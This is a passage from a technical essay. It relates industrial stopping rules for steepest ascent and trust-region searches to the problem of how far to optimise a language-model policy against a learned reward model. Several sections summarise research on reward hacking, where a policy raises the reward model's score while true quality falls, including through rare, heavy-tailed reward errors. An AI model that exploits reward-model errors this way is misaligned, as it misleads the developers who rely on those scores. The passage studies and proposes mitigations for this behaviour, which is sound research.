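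The textbook also applies ridge analysis to a chemical process with four factors, each tested between −1.4 and +1.4. The fitted surface is a saddle, so the predicted conversion rises without limit. The last column of the table subtracts two standard errors from the prediction.

| Distance from centre | Predicted conversion | Standard error | Prediction minus two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
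| 0 | 40.2 | 8.3 | 23.6 |
| 0.7 | 47.2 | 7.8 | 31.7 |
| 1.4 | 55.6 | 9.6 | 36.5 |
| 2.0 | 64.6 | 16.5 | 31.5 |

The predicted result keeps improving along the fitted slope, but a cautious estimate that allows for uncertainty peaks at about 1.4, where the range of the data ends. Beyond that point, uncertainty grows faster than the predicted gain. The textbook suggests making more runs near there before moving further.

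### Climbing a lower confidence bound

Kleijnen and colleagues turned this kind of caution into a rule for choosing both direction and distance. Their method, adapted steepest ascent, looks for the point with the highest lower confidence bound, which is the prediction minus t times its standard error. The value of t depends on the chosen confidence level and the number of runs.

In a balanced factorial experiment without extra centre runs, the standard error of the prediction at distance r is s√(1 + r²). Along the fitted slope, the lower bound is therefore

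b₀ + |b|r − ts√(1 + r²)

Setting its derivative to zero gives

r = |b|/√(t²s² − |b|²)

In one of Kleijnen and colleagues' examples, the slope has length 5, s is 0.5, and a 97.5% bound with very few runs gives t = 12.7. The best distance is then 1.28. With a 90% bound, t is about 3.1, the quantity under the square root becomes negative, and the rule gives no finite distance.

The formula sets a limit only when |b| is less than ts, meaning that the slope is too uncertain to stand out clearly from noise, and this is a serious limitation. In NIST's first experiment, |b| is 11.2 and ts is about 7.3 at the 95% level, so the lower bound rises forever, past a yield of 100%. The centre runs alter the formula slightly but not this condition. Kleijnen and colleagues say that they did not design the method for problems with negligible noise, but the NIST problem is far from noiseless. The bound does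 not account for curvature. They point out that a badly fitting plane inflates the estimate of noise and so shortens the step, though this helps little when a plane fits the original runs well.

The rule is more useful when the slope is weak. It then recommends a point close to the existing runs. Kleijnen and colleagues interpret this as advice to repeat those runs and improve the slope estimate before moving.

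Their two-factor simulations tested the direction of adapted steepest ascent but not its step length. They repeated each four-run experiment 100 times and measured the angle between the chosen direction and the direction of the true peak. When they stretched one factor's scale a thousandfold, ordinary steepest ascent was off by about 90 degrees on average. The adapted method had an average error of 1.8 degrees with low noise and 19.8 degrees with higher noise. With higher noise, its median error was only 0.06 degrees, but in at least one trial in twenty it pointed almost exactly away from the peak, which raised the average.

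The advantage was smaller on a surface with an interaction and no stretched scale. The average errors there were 9.7 and 16.0 degrees with low noise, and 10.1 and 17.3 degrees with higher noise. Kleijnen and colleagues published a correction to the journal version in 2006, which anyone applying the method should consult.

*Response Surface Methodology Revisited* (Angün, Kleijnen and colleagues, 2002) considers another limit on distance, which is that engineers often have to keep other responses, such as purity or service quality, within acceptable limits. The method calculates where the fitted planes predict that the search will reach a limit, goes 80% of the way there, and then repeatedly halves the step to try shorter ones. It chooses the best result that statistical tests show to be both acceptable and an improvement. In a simulated problem with two factors and two such limits, half of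 100 searches ended with a cost no more than about 10% above the true minimum.

### Comparing actual gain with predicted gain

A trust region limits distance in a way that responds to experience. Engineers who design structures often have an accurate but slow simulation and a faster approximation. They used to restrict how far they followed the approximation with "move limits", which they set by intuition. Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues (1998), in *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models*, replaced this with a rule. For a response that the experimenter wants to raise, it works as follows:

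1. Build a model around the current point and find a good predicted point within a given radius.
2. Measure the true response at that point.
3. Divide the actual gain by the predicted gain.
4. Shrink the radius if the ratio is below a low threshold, typically 0.10. Enlarge it if the ratio is above a high one, typically 0.75. Otherwise leave it alone.
5. Move to the new point if the true response improved, then build a new model and repeat.

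The curvature formula converts the thresholds into distances. If the plane has the correct initial slope, the ratio of actual to predicted gain after a distance r is 1 − cr/2g. This is 0.75 at half the best distance, 0.5 at the best distance and zero at the break-even distance. The rule therefore lengthens the next step when the last one covered less than half the best distance, and shortens it when the last one nearly reached or passed the break-even distance. Alexandrov and colleagues do not shrink the region when the gain is larger than predicted, since that error favours the experimenter.

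On the NIST path, each step had a predicted gain of 11.3 points. Taking the average of the original centre runs as the starting yield, the ratios for the five steps are 1.30, 1.35, 0.37, −0.29 and −0.02. The rule would have enlarged the region twice, kept it once and shrunk it twice. (A real trust-region search would also have fitted a new slope after each successful step.)

If every gain is measured from the start of the path, the ratios are instead 1.30, 1.33, 1.01, 0.68 and 0.54. None of them would require a smaller region, because the large early gains hide the later losses. AI developers could make the same mistake by comparing each new policy only with the initial policy. People might still strongly prefer the new policy to the initial one long after it had become worse than last week's version, so developers also need to compare it with a recent version.

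Alexandrov and colleagues prove that, for a smooth response with a finite optimum and models of bounded curvature, their method reaches points where the true slope is as close to zero as one likes. Such a point may be only a local optimum. They also suggest using the ratio to decide when to switch to a better model, or when one that needs less computation would do.

The proof requires each new model to match the true response and its true slope at the current point. The ratio then approaches 1 as the radius shrinks, because the error from curvature falls faster than the predicted gain. Alexandrov and colleagues say the theory allows some inaccuracy in the slope, but a slope fitted to noisy data can be badly wrong.

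With the 100 factors discussed earlier, the predicted gain is about twelve times the true gain even for a tiny step. The ratio of true to predicted gain approaches 0.08 instead of 1 as the steps get smaller, so the rule keeps shrinking the region although a short step would still help. Shrinking the region reduces the error from curvature but not the error in the slope, which only new data can correct.

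### Adding data when the region gets small

*Stochastic Trust-Region Response-Surface Method (STRONG)* (Chang, Hong and Wan, 2013) adapted the rule to computer simulations with random results. The method fits a plane while the region is large and a second-order equation once the radius falls below a set value. A new point must pass both the ratio test and a significance test of whether the improvement is real.

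If a point fails either test while the region is large, the region shrinks. If it fails when the region is already small, the method collects more data, both to improve the fitted surface and to measure the current and proposed points more precisely. The region becomes smaller during this stage, and each time its radius halves, the method needs at least 17 times as many runs to measure the response at a proposed point and 5 times as many to estimate the slope. The effects of curvature fall with the square of the radius, while random error falls only with the square root of the number of runs, so the number of runs used to measure the response must grow with the fourth power of the inverse of the radius.

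Chang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited runs, the true slope comes arbitrarily close to zero at some of the points the method visits. They assume a smooth response with bounded slope and curvature, no limits on the factors, and estimates that become exact as data accumulate. When the slope comes from a fitted surface, they also assume the true surface is quadratic, which they defend as a good approximation within a small region. The theorem does not guarantee the result of a search with a fixed number of runs.

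Chang and colleagues tested STRONG on 24 problems, combining four mathematical surfaces with 2, 6 or 14 factors and two kinds of noise, and allowed 4,000 simulated runs for each search. They write that STRONG beat all three competing methods on every problem when the searches began from a fixed point, but in their table it ranks first on 17 of the 24. It did better than an automated version of ordinary response surface methodology on 22 problems from the fixed start and on 19 from random starts. Its worst result from the fixed start was on a quadratic surface, where it left 45% of the original gap to the optimum and the ordinary method left about 3%. The results support adjusting the region automatically, but they don't show that STRONG is always the better choice.

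The test settings were also more permissive than the thresholds of 0.10 and 0.75. STRONG accepted a point if the ratio was at least 0.01 and the improvement passed the significance test, and it enlarged the region if the ratio was at least 0.3. SimOpt's *Stochastic Trust-Region Response-Surface Method (STRONG)*, which documents a software version, lists the same values as defaults. Under the curvature formula, a ratio of 0.3 means the search has already gone 40% beyond the best distance. The risk is limited because each enlargement is only 11% and the method fits a new surface after every move.

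### The ratio test with human judgements

Developers could apply the same test to a reward model. Proximal Policy Optimization already limits the size of each update, but it doesn't compare the reward model's predictions with new human judgements, so it can't adjust the limit when the reward model is wrong.

Suppose the reward model scores a new policy's answers about 1.0 higher than a recent version's on every question. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people will prefer the new answers 73% of the time. If people actually prefer them 60% of the time, the implied gain is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so the ratio of implied to predicted gain is also about 0.41. By Alexandrov and colleagues' thresholds, the developer should accept the new policy but not take a larger step next time.

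The main difficulty is again noise. With single runs, the ratio for one step of the NIST path has a standard deviation of about 0.9, so the engineer could not have distinguished a ratio of 0.37 from 1. With 100 independent human comparisons, the ratio of 0.41 would have a standard error of about 0.20, and a 95% interval would run from roughly 0 to 0.8. That range includes values at which one would shrink, keep or enlarge the region. A thousand comparisons would narrow the interval to between about 0.3 and 0.5.

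Smaller steps are harder to check. If the predicted gain were 0.1 instead of 1.0, the developer would need about a hundred times as many comparisons to estimate the ratio with the same precision. Testing after every small update would therefore make little sense. A developer with a fixed budget for human judgements would learn more by letting the policy move a moderate distance and then making enough comparisons to tell whether the predicted improvement was real.

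## Mathematical results on how far to follow a learned reward

The ratio test needs new human judgements after each move. Theorists have also asked how far a developer can safely follow a reward model between judgements, given some knowledge of its accuracy. One answer expresses the model's accuracy as the angle between the learned slope and the true one, much as the confidence cone does.

### Why a helpful direction can turn harmful

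Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied it in systems with a finite number of situations and a finite number of actions in each. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. The policy's average total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that situation. Plotted against these frequencies, the true response is exactly a plane, so curvature cannot be why a long path goes wrong.

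The problem comes from the edges of the set of possible policies. Because probabilities cannot fall below zero, this set is a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Its corners are policies that never choose at random. Each reward function corresponds to a direction in the solid, and two reward functions rank all policies identically exactly when they have the same direction.

If the policy starts inside the solid and the reward model's direction is less than 90 degrees from the true one, following the reward model raises the true reward until the path hits a face. To keep raising the reward model's score, the path then has to turn and slide along the face, which may lower the true reward.

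In a small example, a chatbot answers one question with A, B or C, each a third of the time. The reward model scores the answers 2, 1 and −3, while their true values are 1, 2 and −3. The angle between the two sets of values is about 22 degrees.

| Stage | Share of A, B and C | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| C reaches zero | 5/9, 4/9, 0 | 1.56 | 1.44 |
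| End | 1, 0, 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

At first the chatbot mostly learns to avoid C, which everyone agrees is bad. Once C is gone, the only way to raise the score is to replace B with A, and the reward model is wrong to score A above B.

The true reward can start to fall at a face only if the angle between the two rewards exceeds the angle between the reward model's slope and the perpendicular to the face. In the example, these angles are 22 and 11 degrees. Karwowski and colleagues also prove that the score gained per unit of distance never increases along a path of steepest ascent. Later stretches of the path therefore point further from the reward model's slope and are more likely to lower the true reward.

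### A stopping rule based on the angle

Suppose the developer knows that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ. According to Theorem 1 of Karwowski and colleagues, a move from one policy to another cannot lower the true reward, whatever the true reward is within that angle, if and only if

score gained / distance moved ≥ sin θ × full slope

The full slope is the gain per unit of distance when moving along the reward model's direction. At an angle φ to that direction, the slope is cos φ times the full slope. In the worst case, the true direction lies at an angle θ on the other side of the model's direction, so the move is safe only if φ + θ is at most 90 degrees, or equivalently cos φ ≥ sin θ.

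Corollary 1 turns this into a stopping rule: stop just before the first step that fails the test. If the gain per unit of distance never increases along the path, the rule picks the policy on the path with the best worst-case true reward. (The paper's pseudocode prints the inequality the wrong way round, so anyone implementing the rule should follow the corollary.)

With an angle bound of 20 degrees, sin θ is 0.34, so training stops when the gain per unit of distance falls below 34% of the full slope. The path can turn up to 70 degrees away from the reward model's direction before training stops. With a bound of 52 degrees, the half-angle that NIST gave for its confidence cone, the threshold rises to 79% and the path can turn only 38 degrees. With the 73-degree error typical of the earlier example with 100 factors, the threshold would be 96%.

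In the chatbot example, replacing B with A gains only 19% of the full slope, less than the 37% that a 22-degree bound requires. The rule therefore stops when C reaches zero, where the true reward is highest on the path. But the developer could equally have been unlucky. If the true values had been about 2.7, −0.1 and −2.6, the angle would still have been 22 degrees and the rule would have stopped in the same place, with a true reward of 1.44 instead of the 2.7 available from A alone.

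The rule sets no limit on a straight path such as the NIST path, because the fitted plane predicts the same gain at every step and the ratio stays at 100%. The rule accounts for errors in direction but not for curvature, which the engineer also had to deal with.

A chatbot's average rating is linear in the probabilities of its answers, so the assumption of a plane is more reasonable there. The angle is harder to interpret because it depends on the rewards for every possible output, with a string of random characters weighted as heavily as a sensible reply. A developer could estimate θ well and still learn little about the answers people actually see. Distances between policies would also take a lot of computation to estimate for a large model.

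Karwowski and colleagues also describe the policy with the best worst-case reward among all policies, not just those on one path. It maximises the frequency vector's component along the reward model's direction, minus tan θ times the perpendicular component. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) develops a related method that estimates how often the current policy takes each action compared with a reference policy, uses this to construct the worst plausible reward, and trains the policy against it.

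### What caution cost in the tests

Karwowski and colleagues tested these ideas in small artificial environments: grids, grids with a cliff to avoid, branching trees, and environments with random transitions. For each, they drew a true reward and an unrelated reward at random, then blended them to make ten proxies ranging from very accurate to useless. They optimised each proxy with increasing pressure and tracked the true reward.

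The true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. This figure depends on the mix of proxies, so it is a poor guide to how often a real reward model would fail. Proxies at larger angles tended to produce larger falls and earlier peaks, as expected from the geometry, although the angle explained only about 8% of the variation in the size of the fall.

Early stopping prevented every fall in the true reward, but it also gave up between 10% and 44% of that reward on average, depending on the environment. The average loss was largest in the grids with a cliff. It was smallest in the random environments, where the median loss was about 0.1% and a minority of runs accounted for most of the average. The rule stops whenever some reward within the angle would fall, so it also stops many runs in which the true reward would have kept rising.

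Overestimating θ makes the rule stop too soon. Underestimating it removes the guarantee, so in the worst case the true reward falls as far as it would have without the rule.

### Asking again when the guarantee runs out

A developer who reaches the stopping point could collect more information instead of stopping. Karwowski and colleagues sketch an algorithm for this in an appendix. With the test corrected to match Theorem 1, it works as follows:

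1. Start with a rough reward model and a bound on its angle from the true reward.
2. Find the direction that raises the score fastest from the current policy.
3. If the gain per unit of distance passes the test, move in that direction until the path reaches a face, then return to step 2.
4. If it fails, ask for a better reward model with a tighter bound, and return to step 2.

They prove that the algorithm reaches the best policy for the true reward after a finite number of requests, provided the bounds are always correct and shrink towards zero. They did not test the algorithm.

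In the chatbot example, the developer would ask for help when C reaches zero. Going further towards A would require an angle bound of 11 degrees or less. New comparisons between A and B would show that people prefer B, and the path would turn round and end at a true reward of 2. More judgements of C wouldn't help at this point. The algorithm doesn't specify which questions to ask, but an engineer's new factorial experiment also collects data where the next choice has to be made.

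Of the results described here, this one comes closest to a mathematical rule for re-querying. However, it requires a guaranteed bound, which no finite set of noisy human judgements can provide. A developer could use a 95% confidence cone instead, but over ten such cones with independent errors, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 40%. Reducing the angle from 20 to 10 degrees also takes about four times as much data when noise is the only source of error.

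Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, using a different model, in which resources are limited and the reward omits some of the things a person cares about. They give conditions under which optimising such a reward indefinitely makes the person arbitrarily badly off, and they show that letting the person update the reward over time can lead to better results.

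### How much gain a set of comparisons can support

The angle rule takes the reward model's accuracy as given. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how the achievable gain depends on the number of human comparisons, M, and the KL divergence the developer allows, K.

In their model, each possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any given answer suits a random prompt with probability p. The developer chooses M pairs of answers in advance and learns which answer in each pair is better. A prompt then arrives, and the policy picks a suitable answer. Its average gain over a starting policy that knows nothing about rewards is at most

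σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The two limits come from separate parts of the proof. The starting policy's rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and shifting their mean by δ requires a KL divergence of at least δ²/(2σ²). If the KL divergence is at most K, the mean reward can therefore rise by at most σ√(2K).

The other limit comes from the number of comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons provide no information about any other answer, so the policy can do no better than choosing the best of these 2pM. The highest of n independent normal values is, on average, at most σ√(2 ln n) above the mean, a bound that grows very slowly with n.

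The developer can achieve a gain of this order. They take about √(2M) answers, compare every pair and rank them. The policy then draws a random group of at most e^K suitable answers and gives the highest-ranked one. When the judgements are noisy, the developer ranks answers by the share of comparisons each one wins.

These formulas resemble a path of steepest ascent. For small moves, √K behaves like a distance, and the first limit rises in proportion to it, as it would on a plane. The rise ends at about K = ln(pM), so doubling the number of comparisons raises the justified KL budget by only ln 2, or about 0.69.

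When data is the limiting factor, the gain grows as √(ln M). Increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to 1,000,000 doubles the logarithm, which raises the gain by about 41% (a factor of √2). This leading-order figure ignores p. If only 1% of answers suit a given prompt, the upper limit rises by about 80%, because 1,000 comparisons then cover very few suitable answers.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, generated 600 answers to each and formed 300 pairs per prompt. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 answers, used the small reward model to pick the best of N, and recorded the large model's score for that choice as the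 true reward. They found the N with the highest average true reward.

For the smallest reward model, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak across ten training-set sizes. Lines in √M and M explained 80.3% and 57.1%. But a line in ln M explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fitted the smallest model slightly better than √(ln M) did. The experiment is good evidence that returns diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

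It also doesn't test the 41% figure directly. Each fitted line has its own intercept, so the measured gain could grow by much more or less than √(ln M) does. Aouad and colleagues used the large model's scores to choose N, so the peak is the best a developer could have done with perfect knowledge of when to stop.

### Why this model has no slope to follow

In Aouad and colleagues' theory, knowing that one answer is good gives no information about similar answers. An engineer who finds that 250 minutes gives a better yield than 150 can reasonably try 300, but in this model the expected quality of an answer that nobody has compared is no better than average. The policy therefore has no slope to follow and cannot follow one too far.

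The experiment doesn't share this feature. All 128 test prompts were new, and the reward models still found better answers to them, so they had learned something general about quality. The theory represents this only through p, which Aouad and colleagues describe as a stylised measure of how well comparisons carry over between prompts. The close fit therefore doesn't show that the theory has the right mechanism.

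In the model, the developer must also choose every pair before learning anything about the rewards. Choosing pairs based on earlier results would help even if answers remained unrelated. With a million noise-free comparisons, a knockout tournament can find the best of a million and one answers, while comparing every pair can rank only about 1,400. If every answer suits the prompt and the KL budget is large enough, the tournament winner's expected gain is more than 40% higher than that of the best of the 1,400.

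That advantage comes from not wasting comparisons on poor options. Re-querying along a path has a different benefit because it corrects the slope in a region the policy has just reached. The model has no regions, so its formula leaves out this benefit and can't be used to decide whether to collect 100,000 comparisons all at once or in ten rounds. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection to future work.

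In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use a similar model to study much more capable systems. They prove that a safe reward function may have to contain an enormous amount of information about what people want. For example, suppose the safety threshold is 0.5 on their scale, an optimised but uninformed reward achieves about 0.01, and even a capable system could bring about any given outcome only one time in a million. By their formula, the reward function must then contain at least 2.3 million bits of information, and a single comparison supplies at most one bit.

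They also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however little information the developer can supply, there is some reward function that improves on the starting policy when optimised by some limited amount. The theorem supports limited optimisation but doesn't identify how much is right. Their main result assumes independent rewards. They extend it to clusters of outcomes with identical rewards and argue that the requirement could remain very large. They suggest continued learning from people as a possible remedy.

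### Rare but very large errors

The √K limit depends on the fact that normal distributions produce few extreme values. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined what happens when a reward model occasionally makes enormous mistakes. They write the score as true quality plus an error and ask whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential.

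If the scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, for t of at least 1. The starting policy then gives an answer scoring above 1,000 once in a billion times. Raising this to once in a thousand adds 1.5 to the average score, with a KL divergence of only 0.013. If the scores were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, that much KL divergence could add at most 0.14. Giving answers that score above a million once in a million times also adds 1.5, with a KL divergence of about 0.00003.

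When the extreme scores come from errors, people gain almost nothing, because 999 answers in a thousand are the same as before. If true quality is normally distributed among the starting policy's answers, a KL limit of K caps the loss at σ√(2K), just as it caps the gain. But the limit doesn't ensure that a higher score brings any improvement in quality.

Light-tailed errors that are independent of true quality are much less dangerous. Under a KL penalty, the ideal policy reweights each answer by exp(score/τ), which is the product of a factor for quality and a factor for error. The policy therefore selects for quality as if the error were absent, though some of its KL divergence comes from selecting for error. If quality and error are normal with equal variance, half of the gain in score is a gain in quality, however far training goes. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*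 (2024) considers only the top scores and reaches a similar conclusion. Normal errors do little harm there, but if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than true quality, higher scores within that top group go with lower quality.

Independence is a strong assumption. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true quality has a standard deviation of 1. The reward model makes errors only on answers within one standard deviation of the average, and those errors have a variance of 4. The reward model is unbiased at every level of quality, yet nearly all very high scores go to mediocre answers with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues say that the quality of the selected answers returns to the average as the cut-off rises. By my calculation it instead approaches one standard deviation above average, but in either case stricter selection eventually stops helping.

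Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 chatbot answers looked roughly normal. Scores for random text looked roughly normal in one model and were ambiguous in the other. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Giving the best one 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13.35, a very small gain for that much divergence. Since other researchers had seen true reward fall in similar models, they suspected that errors and quality are not independent in practice.

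*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in an answer's probability more heavily. In the example above, raising an answer's probability from one in a billion to one in a thousand gives a KL divergence of 0.013 but an order-2 Rényi divergence of 6.9. The paper proves that limiting Rényi divergence also limits how far the average score can rise, provided the score's tails are lighter than a power law, even if they are heavier than exponential. The theorem doesn't guarantee that true quality improves.

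They also trained a small language model on reward-model scores raised to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, which preserves the ranking of answers but makes the tails heavier. With a KL penalty, a stronger reward model's rating of the answers rose and then collapsed, while with a Rényi penalty it generally rose and levelled off. Some of that stability may come from a stronger penalty, because they gave both penalties the same weight and Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL.

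### The KL penalty and the ridge-analysis multiplier

The weight of the KL penalty plays the same role as the multiplier μ in ridge analysis, and Zhang and colleagues derive it in the same way, from an explicit limit on distance. A ridge-analysis path bends with the fitted curvature, and the predicted response along it can peak. The KL solution instead follows a straight line in log-odds and never reverses, because it changes the log-odds between any two answers in proportion to the difference in their scores. In the three-answer example, the average true reward along this line rises to 1.26, at a KL divergence of about 0.44, and then declines towards 1. The score rises along the whole line, so the peak cannot be detected from the score.

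Ridge analysis also usually gives a standard error at each distance, which can show the experimenter where to make more runs. With a fixed weight, the KL penalty at a given distance is the same whether the reward model learned from 1,000 comparisons or 1,000,000. Kwa and colleagues note that developers often adjust the weight during training to keep KL near a target, but they still have to choose the target. Aouad and colleagues' theory suggests a target near ln(pM), but p is a property of their simplified model that nobody has measured for a real chatbot.

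KL divergence also differs from distance in coded units because it is an average over everything a policy produces. When an engineer moves 1.4 coded units from the centre, every run takes place at that distance. A policy can stay very close to its starting point on average while one answer in a thousand falls far outside the reward model's data.

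## Simulated searches that test industrial stopping rules

NIST advises following a path "until there is no further improvement in the response", but its own example showed that a single drop may be noise. Statisticians have therefore proposed more definite stopping rules and tested them on simulated searches.

### Scoring a rule against a known peak

To test a stopping rule by simulation, a statistician writes down a formula for the true response along a path, and so knows where it peaks. A computer adds random noise to the true value at each step, and the statistician applies the rule to the noisy results. The statistician then scores the rule on how close its chosen step comes to the true peak and how many runs the search used. Repeating the search many times with fresh noise shows whether a good result was luck. *An Empirical Investigation of Optimum-Seeking in the Computer Simulation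 Situation* defended this kind of trial on the grounds that no mathematical theory predicts which search method will suit which problem.

The score holds only for the chosen formula and noise level. A simulation can show that a rule works on parabolas, but not how many real processes are close to parabolas.

### One drop, or three in a row

The simplest rule is to stop at the first result lower than the one before. More patient experimenters wait for two or three drops in a row. Under all of these rules, the experimenter then goes back to the step with the highest measured response.

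Stopping at the first drop is likely to end a search too early, even when the response is rising quickly. If the response rises by one standard deviation of the noise at each step, the next result will still be lower than the last about 24% of the time, and the chance of at least one such false drop within five steps is about 75% or more. Waiting for three drops in a row is likely to end the search too late. Near the top of a hill the response is almost flat, and four results from a flat response will be in strictly falling order only once in 24 times, so the search will probably continue until the response is clearly falling.

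In the simulations from *Stopping rules for steepest ascent in experimental optimization*, stopping after one or two drops failed to locate the peak even with little noise and strong curvature. Waiting for three drops located it reliably but took considerably more runs than the other rules.

A compromise is to compare the latest response with the one two steps earlier. Half the difference between them estimates the slope per step, and the experimenter stops if this estimate is negative and significant at the 25% level. If single runs have a standard deviation of σ, the search stops when the response has fallen by at least about 0.95σ over two steps. A 25% test gives many false alarms by ordinary scientific standards, but a stricter test would let the search run further past the peak. The best level depends on the slope and curvature, which the experimenter doesn't know, so 25% is only a reasonable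 choice for a range of cases.

### A test that needs a guess at the number of steps

Myers and Khuri proposed a more formal rule in 1979. Del Castillo (2007), in *Process Optimization*, sets it out as follows:

1. Do nothing until a response is lower than the one before it. Keep the last response before the drop as a reference.
2. Subtract the reference from each new response.
3. If the difference is at or below a lower limit, stop and return to the best step so far.
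4. If it is at or above an upper limit, treat the response as still rising, discard the reference and wait for another drop.
5. If it is between the limits, make another run and compare it with the same reference.

The limits are equally far from zero, and the lower one is

a = Φ⁻¹(1/2κ) × σ√2

where κ is the experimenter's guess at the number of steps to the peak. The factor σ√2 is the standard deviation of the difference between two runs. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so a flat response would give a difference below a with probability 1/2κ. With κ = 10 this is 5%, and the limit is −2.33σ. A larger guess makes the rule more patient.

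The table applies the rule to an invented sequence. The true response is a parabola that starts at 50 and peaks at 60 on the fifth step, σ is 2, and the experimenter has correctly guessed κ = 5. The limits are then −3.6 and +3.6.

| Step | True response | Measured response | Difference from reference | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.6 | 54.5 | – | Continue |
| 2 | 56.4 | 58.0 | – | Continue |
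| 3 | 58.4 | 56.9 | −1.1 (from step 2) | Keep testing |
| 4 | 59.6 | 60.5 | +2.5 (from step 2) | Keep testing |
| 5 | 60.0 | 62.1 | +4.1 (from step 2) | Still rising |
| 6 | 59.6 | 59.3 | −2.8 (from step 5) | Keep testing |
| 7 | 58.4 | 59.6 | −2.5 (from step 5) | Keep testing |
| 8 | 56.4 | 55.8 | −6.3 (from step 5) | Stop, return to step 5 |

An experimenter who stopped at the first drop would have quit at step 3 and returned to step 2, with less than two-thirds of the available gain. Under the 25% rule, the search would have stopped at step 7. If the next two results had been 54.0 and 49.2, waiting for two drops in a row would have taken nine steps and waiting for three would have taken ten. Under every rule except the first-drop rule, the experimenter would have returned to step 5.

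*Process Optimization* reports that in simulations on parabolas, the Myers-Khuri rule tends to stop a little after the peak. The rule is sensitive to noise that isn't normally distributed. Guessing too few steps does more harm than guessing too many, so a high guess is safer.

The rule can allow a large drop before stopping a search when the noise is large. In the NIST search, a guess of five steps would have put the lower limit at about −13.6 points. The engineer stopped after two drops, when the yield was only 3.5 points below its highest value, so the search would have continued under the rule.

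### Fitting a parabola along the path

The recursive parabolic rule, which del Castillo introduced in 1997, uses the whole sequence of results instead of comparing two at a time. It assumes that the response after t steps is

θ₀ + θ₁t + θ₂t²

The experimenter takes θ₀ from the centre runs of the original experiment and θ₁ from the length of the fitted slope. The curvature, θ₂, is the only unknown. It starts from a guess, and each new response Y(t) changes it by

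[Pt²/(1 + Pt⁴)] × [Y(t) − θ₀ − θ₁t − θ₂t²]

The second bracket is the amount by which the parabola missed the new result. P measures the remaining uncertainty about the curvature, and after each step it shrinks to P/(1 + Pt⁴). P shrinks very quickly because of the fourth power, so the starting guess soon stops mattering.

The parabola's slope at step t is θ₁ + 2θ₂t. The experimenter stops when this is more than three standard errors below zero, where the standard error is 2tσ√P. If the assumptions held and the true slope were zero, this test would give a false alarm about once in 770 times. On the invented sequence, with the correct starting value and slope, the rule stops at step 7.

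The 1997 simulations found that this rule and the Myers-Khuri rule both did considerably better than counting drops. But *Process Optimization* gives an example in which the parabolic rule fails. The true response is a fourth-degree polynomial that rises steeply at first, then more slowly, and peaks at 83.9 at step 15.1. The noise has a standard deviation of about 5.5. The rule stops at step 7 and returns to step 6, where the true response is 38.2. A parabola that starts as steeply as this response has to turn down early to fit the slower rise that follows, so the rule stops while the true response is still rising.

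Miró-Quesada and del Castillo (2004), in *An Enhanced Recursive Stopping Rule for Steepest Ascent Searches*, changed the original rule to deal with such shapes. Their version re-estimates all three coefficients at each step, fits only the most recent results, and rescales the step numbers. The number of results to use comes from a table and is smaller when the slope is large relative to the noise. The enhanced rule also stops on weaker evidence, using a 5% test. They simulated responses that weren't parabolas and noise that wasn't normal. The original rule stopped before the peak when the response wasn't quadratic, while the enhanced rule and the Myers-Khuri rule performed satisfactorily in most of the conditions tested.

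### When the rules appear to disagree

*A Study of Stopping Rules in the Steepest Ascent Methodology* (García-Nava, Rodríguez-Picón and colleagues, 2022) applied the Myers-Khuri rule and both parabolic rules to two simulated processes. For each process, the study fitted a plane in seven factors to 262 runs, then followed a path for 14 steps.

| Rule | First process: steps to stop | First process: best response | Second process: steps to stop | Second process: best response |
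|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myers-Khuri | 14 | 6.37 | 3 | 232.75 |
| Recursive parabolic | 5 | 4.62 | 4 | 232.75 |
| Enhanced parabolic | 5 | 4.62 | 3 | 232.75 |

In the simulated searches, the stopping rules performed similarly when the response followed a simple curve and differently when it behaved stochastically, moving up and down without a fixed trend.

The second process was an easy test. Its fitted slope was about 95 times the standard deviation of the noise, and the response rose from 163 to 233 in two steps, then fell more steeply with each step. Stopping at the first drop would have found the same best point.

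In the first process, the slope was about the same size as the noise. The parabolic rules returned to step 0, so their searches gained nothing, even though the response rose from about 4.4 over the first six steps to about 5.0 over most of the later ones. The Myers-Khuri rule therefore correctly continued the search, but its result of 6.37 exaggerates its advantage, because it came from a single run and the runs on either side gave 5.10 and 4.87. García-Nava and colleagues followed each path only once, so their results don't show how often the ranking would hold with different noise.

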